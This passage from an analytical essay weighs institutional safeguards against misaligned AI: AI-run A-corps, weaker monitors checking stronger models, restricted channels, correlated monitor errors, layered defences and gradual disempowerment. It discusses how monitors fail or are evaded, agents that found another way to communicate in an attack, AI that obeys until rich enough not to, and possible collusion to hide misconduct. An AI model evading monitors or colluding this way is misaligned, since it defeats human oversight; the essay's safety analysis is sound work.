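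One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate. Since almost any goal requires money and computing power, the AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail. The surviving A-corps would have something to lose and a stable identity, so the law could punish them.

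Participation would have to be compulsory, because an agent that could do business without an A-corp could avoid its liabilities. A human owner might also withdraw an A-corp's assets, leaving its AI managers with no stake in it. Critics worry that an AI would behave well until it had enough wealth to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could confiscate such a company's assets, and that other A-corps would help defend the legal order they profit from. Both replies assume that the courts and their allies remain stronger than the offender, so A-corps help with the copying problem but not with the balance of power.

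### Monitors that fall behind

Since people will need AI to monitor large groups of fast agents, one proposal is to have a trusted but weaker AI supervise a stronger one. Once people trust the stronger system, it can supervise the next.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight of a more capable system would succeed in four games. They measured the gap in ability using Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point advantage gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. At a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in detecting backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. Success rates fell further as the gap widened.

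These games are contests of skill, but an institution can also restrict what the stronger side can do. Krier responds to such objections on this basis in his August 2026 essay. He compares believing that a smart enough model will always defeat its monitors to believing that a fast enough car can get past a speed bump by accelerating.

### Narrow channels

An agent can persuade a monitor only by communicating with it. Krier suggests limiting this communication to fixed formats, sending messages through a randomly chosen reviewer, or using monitors that don't remember earlier exchanges. The purchasing agent, for example, might submit only a supplier's number, a price and three quotes. The finance office's software would check these against its limits, and the agent could not argue for an exception.

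Restricting agents to a fixed format works well when a task can be done by filling in a form. If the agent's job is to write software or a research plan, the result can't be reduced to a few numbers, so a reviewer must read and judge what the agent wrote. A format also restricts only the communication that goes through it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found another way to communicate.

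Krier also relies on agents being unable to move to a system with looser rules. Customers may prefer a company whose agents are less restricted and work faster. Krier expects many people to accept some loss of performance in return for reliability, as they do with security software on office computers. That is plausible for bookkeeping, but less so for companies racing to build the most capable model.

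### Easier checking

Krier's second reply is that a monitor needn't be as capable as the system it checks, because checking work is generally easier than producing it. For example, a finished sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to solve.

Other work is much harder to check. To judge whether a plan to reorganize a hospital will harm patients, a reviewer must predict its effects, which is most of the work of making a good plan. The low success rate for detecting backdoors suggests that deliberate flaws are especially hard to find, since code can do everything its buyer asked for and still contain one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reviews seven ways to align AI models and concludes that four could fail if evaluating a task is not much easier than doing it. Training from human feedback is one of the four, so this problem affects controls on the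 model itself as well as institutions.

Krier proposes giving each monitor a small part of the work to check, but he concedes that this "isn't a panacea". Parts that look harmless separately may be dangerous together, so someone still has to understand the whole.

### Varied monitors

Krier also recommends using many different models as monitors so that one can catch what another misses. This depends on the models making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

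*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and changing a model's architecture might not be enough to reverse it. Some of the similarity may be less worrying, because many good models will choose the same wrong answer if it is close to the right one. These studies measure errors on test questions, so they don't show that models would overlook the same misconduct or help one another hide it. But they do show that buying monitors from several companies doesn't make them independent.

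### The arithmetic of layered defences

Engineers often protect against disasters with several layers of defence, so that if one fails, another can still work. Dung and Mai give an example with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the layers add no protection.

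A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose a company uses safety training, limits on permissions, an AI monitor and an outside auditor, and each fails in 10% of dangerous cases. If the failures are independent, all four fail in 0.1⁴ of cases, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a common cause defeats all four in 5% of cases, and that they otherwise fail independently as before. The chance of joint failure is

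0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%, which is 500 times as high. The answer is still about 5% if each layer's 10% failure rate already includes the common cause.

| Defences | Chance that all fail |
|---|---:|
| Four independent layers | 0.01% |
| Four layers with a common cause of failure | 5.01% |
| Eight layers with the same common cause | 5.00% |
| Four layers with the common cause, plus a fifth that it doesn't affect | 0.50% |

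Doubling the number of layers barely helps if the same cause defeats them all. Adding one layer that the cause doesn't affect reduces the risk tenfold, even though that layer is no more reliable than the others.

A good argument for institutions is that some of them don't depend on how developers train models. A bank that refuses an AI agent's payments above $5,000 will do so whatever the agent's aims are. Dung and Mai conclude that the cheapest training methods share nearly all their weaknesses, and they see governance controls as promising partly because these work so differently from training. Their analysis is exploratory and relies on judgement instead of measured failure rates.

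But an AI monitor may share weaknesses with the agents it watches, especially if both run on the same model. An auditor that relies on AI to do most of its reading may share them too. Safeguards can also fail together for reasons outside the technology. A company that is falling behind its competitors might shorten its safety training, loosen permissions and hire a more lenient auditor in the same month.

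### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their institutions without any AI breaking a rule. Kulveit and colleagues argued this in 2025, calling the process gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's labour and consent. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a factory needs workers. If AI does this work, a strike no longer stops production and a government loses less by ignoring its citizens.

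*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes how people would lose influence to AI. They would lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions. AI systems would produce much of the culture and might exploit people's psychological weaknesses. The state could become an efficient AI-run bureaucracy with little democratic participation. Each change would make the others harder to resist. Sanctions offer little protection against this because they depend on detecting violations, and every step might be legal.

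*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did, governments could tax those wages. Truthful AI advisers could also warn political leaders and company heads that they were about to lose control. These leaders should be able to coordinate, since only a few countries and companies would be in the lead. The paper estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

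This reply is more reassuring for owners than for everyone else, and the notes acknowledge that only a small fraction of people might hold significant capital. They also say the argument could fail if people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, while those who refuse to use such systems fall behind. Taxing AI's income also requires a government that still answers to voters, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this accountability would last.

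Jedlička objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run on it. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

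The history of technology suggests that resistance is likely, but it may not succeed. Workers who organize while companies still need them can demand lasting protections, such as a share of ownership, but those who wait may no longer have the leverage to do so. The notes recommend postponing work on gradual disempowerment because people will understand it better once it begins. Waiting is reasonable for problems that laws can still correct later, but it is risky for voting rights and ownership because people would need both to make those corrections.

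### Diverting effort from alignment

Work on institutions could also make AI less safe by diverting money and attention from alignment. If a superhuman system would defeat any monitor, designing markets and credentials takes time away from learning to build a system that doesn't need to be defeated. Less effort is probably diverted than this suggests, because most lawyers who draft audit rules would not otherwise be studying neural networks. But the two fields do compete for limited funding, computing power and attention from politicians.

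Institutions can also make better alignment possible. Dung and Mai found the fewest weaknesses in two methods. Companies are unlikely to adopt either one, because these methods would make AI more expensive or less capable. One method, Scientist AI, would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop such methods, and that political action could make developers more willing to accept the drawbacks.

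A related worry is that talk of institutions shields weak self-regulation from criticism. Keep The Future Human, a website that warns against building artificial general intelligence soon, describes a few companies racing one another with little regulation or outside oversight. Such companies might prefer discussing an ecosystem of safeguards to accepting a law that could stop a release. Some supporters of the institutional approach work for these companies. Krier, for example, is Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy, according to *From "Shoggoth Lipstick" to "Sand God Swarm"*, a critique of his essay.

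Krier's argument can be right whoever employs him, and he doesn't propose institutions as a substitute for alignment. The worry is more justified when a company offers a voluntary promise, such as the White House accord, in place of an enforceable duty. If a company cut spending on safety training after hiring outside auditors, that would be a sign that audits were replacing alignment work.

### Many agents or one dominant system

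Much of this dispute depends on whether there will be many AI systems of similar ability or one that dominates. *If Anyone Builds It* says this is hard to predict. It also counts copies that work towards the same end as a single AI, so having many agents doesn't guarantee a balance of power.

The argument that institutions can hold in a world of many AI systems depends on three conditions. The agents' goals must differ enough that they don't all unite against the rules, monitors must fail for different reasons, and the legal order must make agents lose something if they rob people. A-corps are an attempt to meet the third condition by putting human owners and AI managers under the same property law. The opposing argument depends on AI systems being able to cooperate closely with one another and gaining more by excluding people than by trading with them. Experiments with today's models can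 test parts of both arguments, such as whether agents from rival developers report one another's misconduct, but they can't show what much more capable systems would do.

If one system dominates, fines and competition do little to constrain it. Krier's assurance that a modular system can survive a single mistake doesn't apply either, because no other part can contain the mistake. Thompson's argument would still offer some hope, but only if people produced something useful to the system that it couldn't get with fewer resources without them.

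Institutions could still matter before such a system existed, because they would restrain developers instead of the AI. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would itself require an institution through which governments agree on limits, inspect large data centres and punish violations. The halt would have to take effect before anyone trained the system, so governments would have to act with only forecasts of what it could do.
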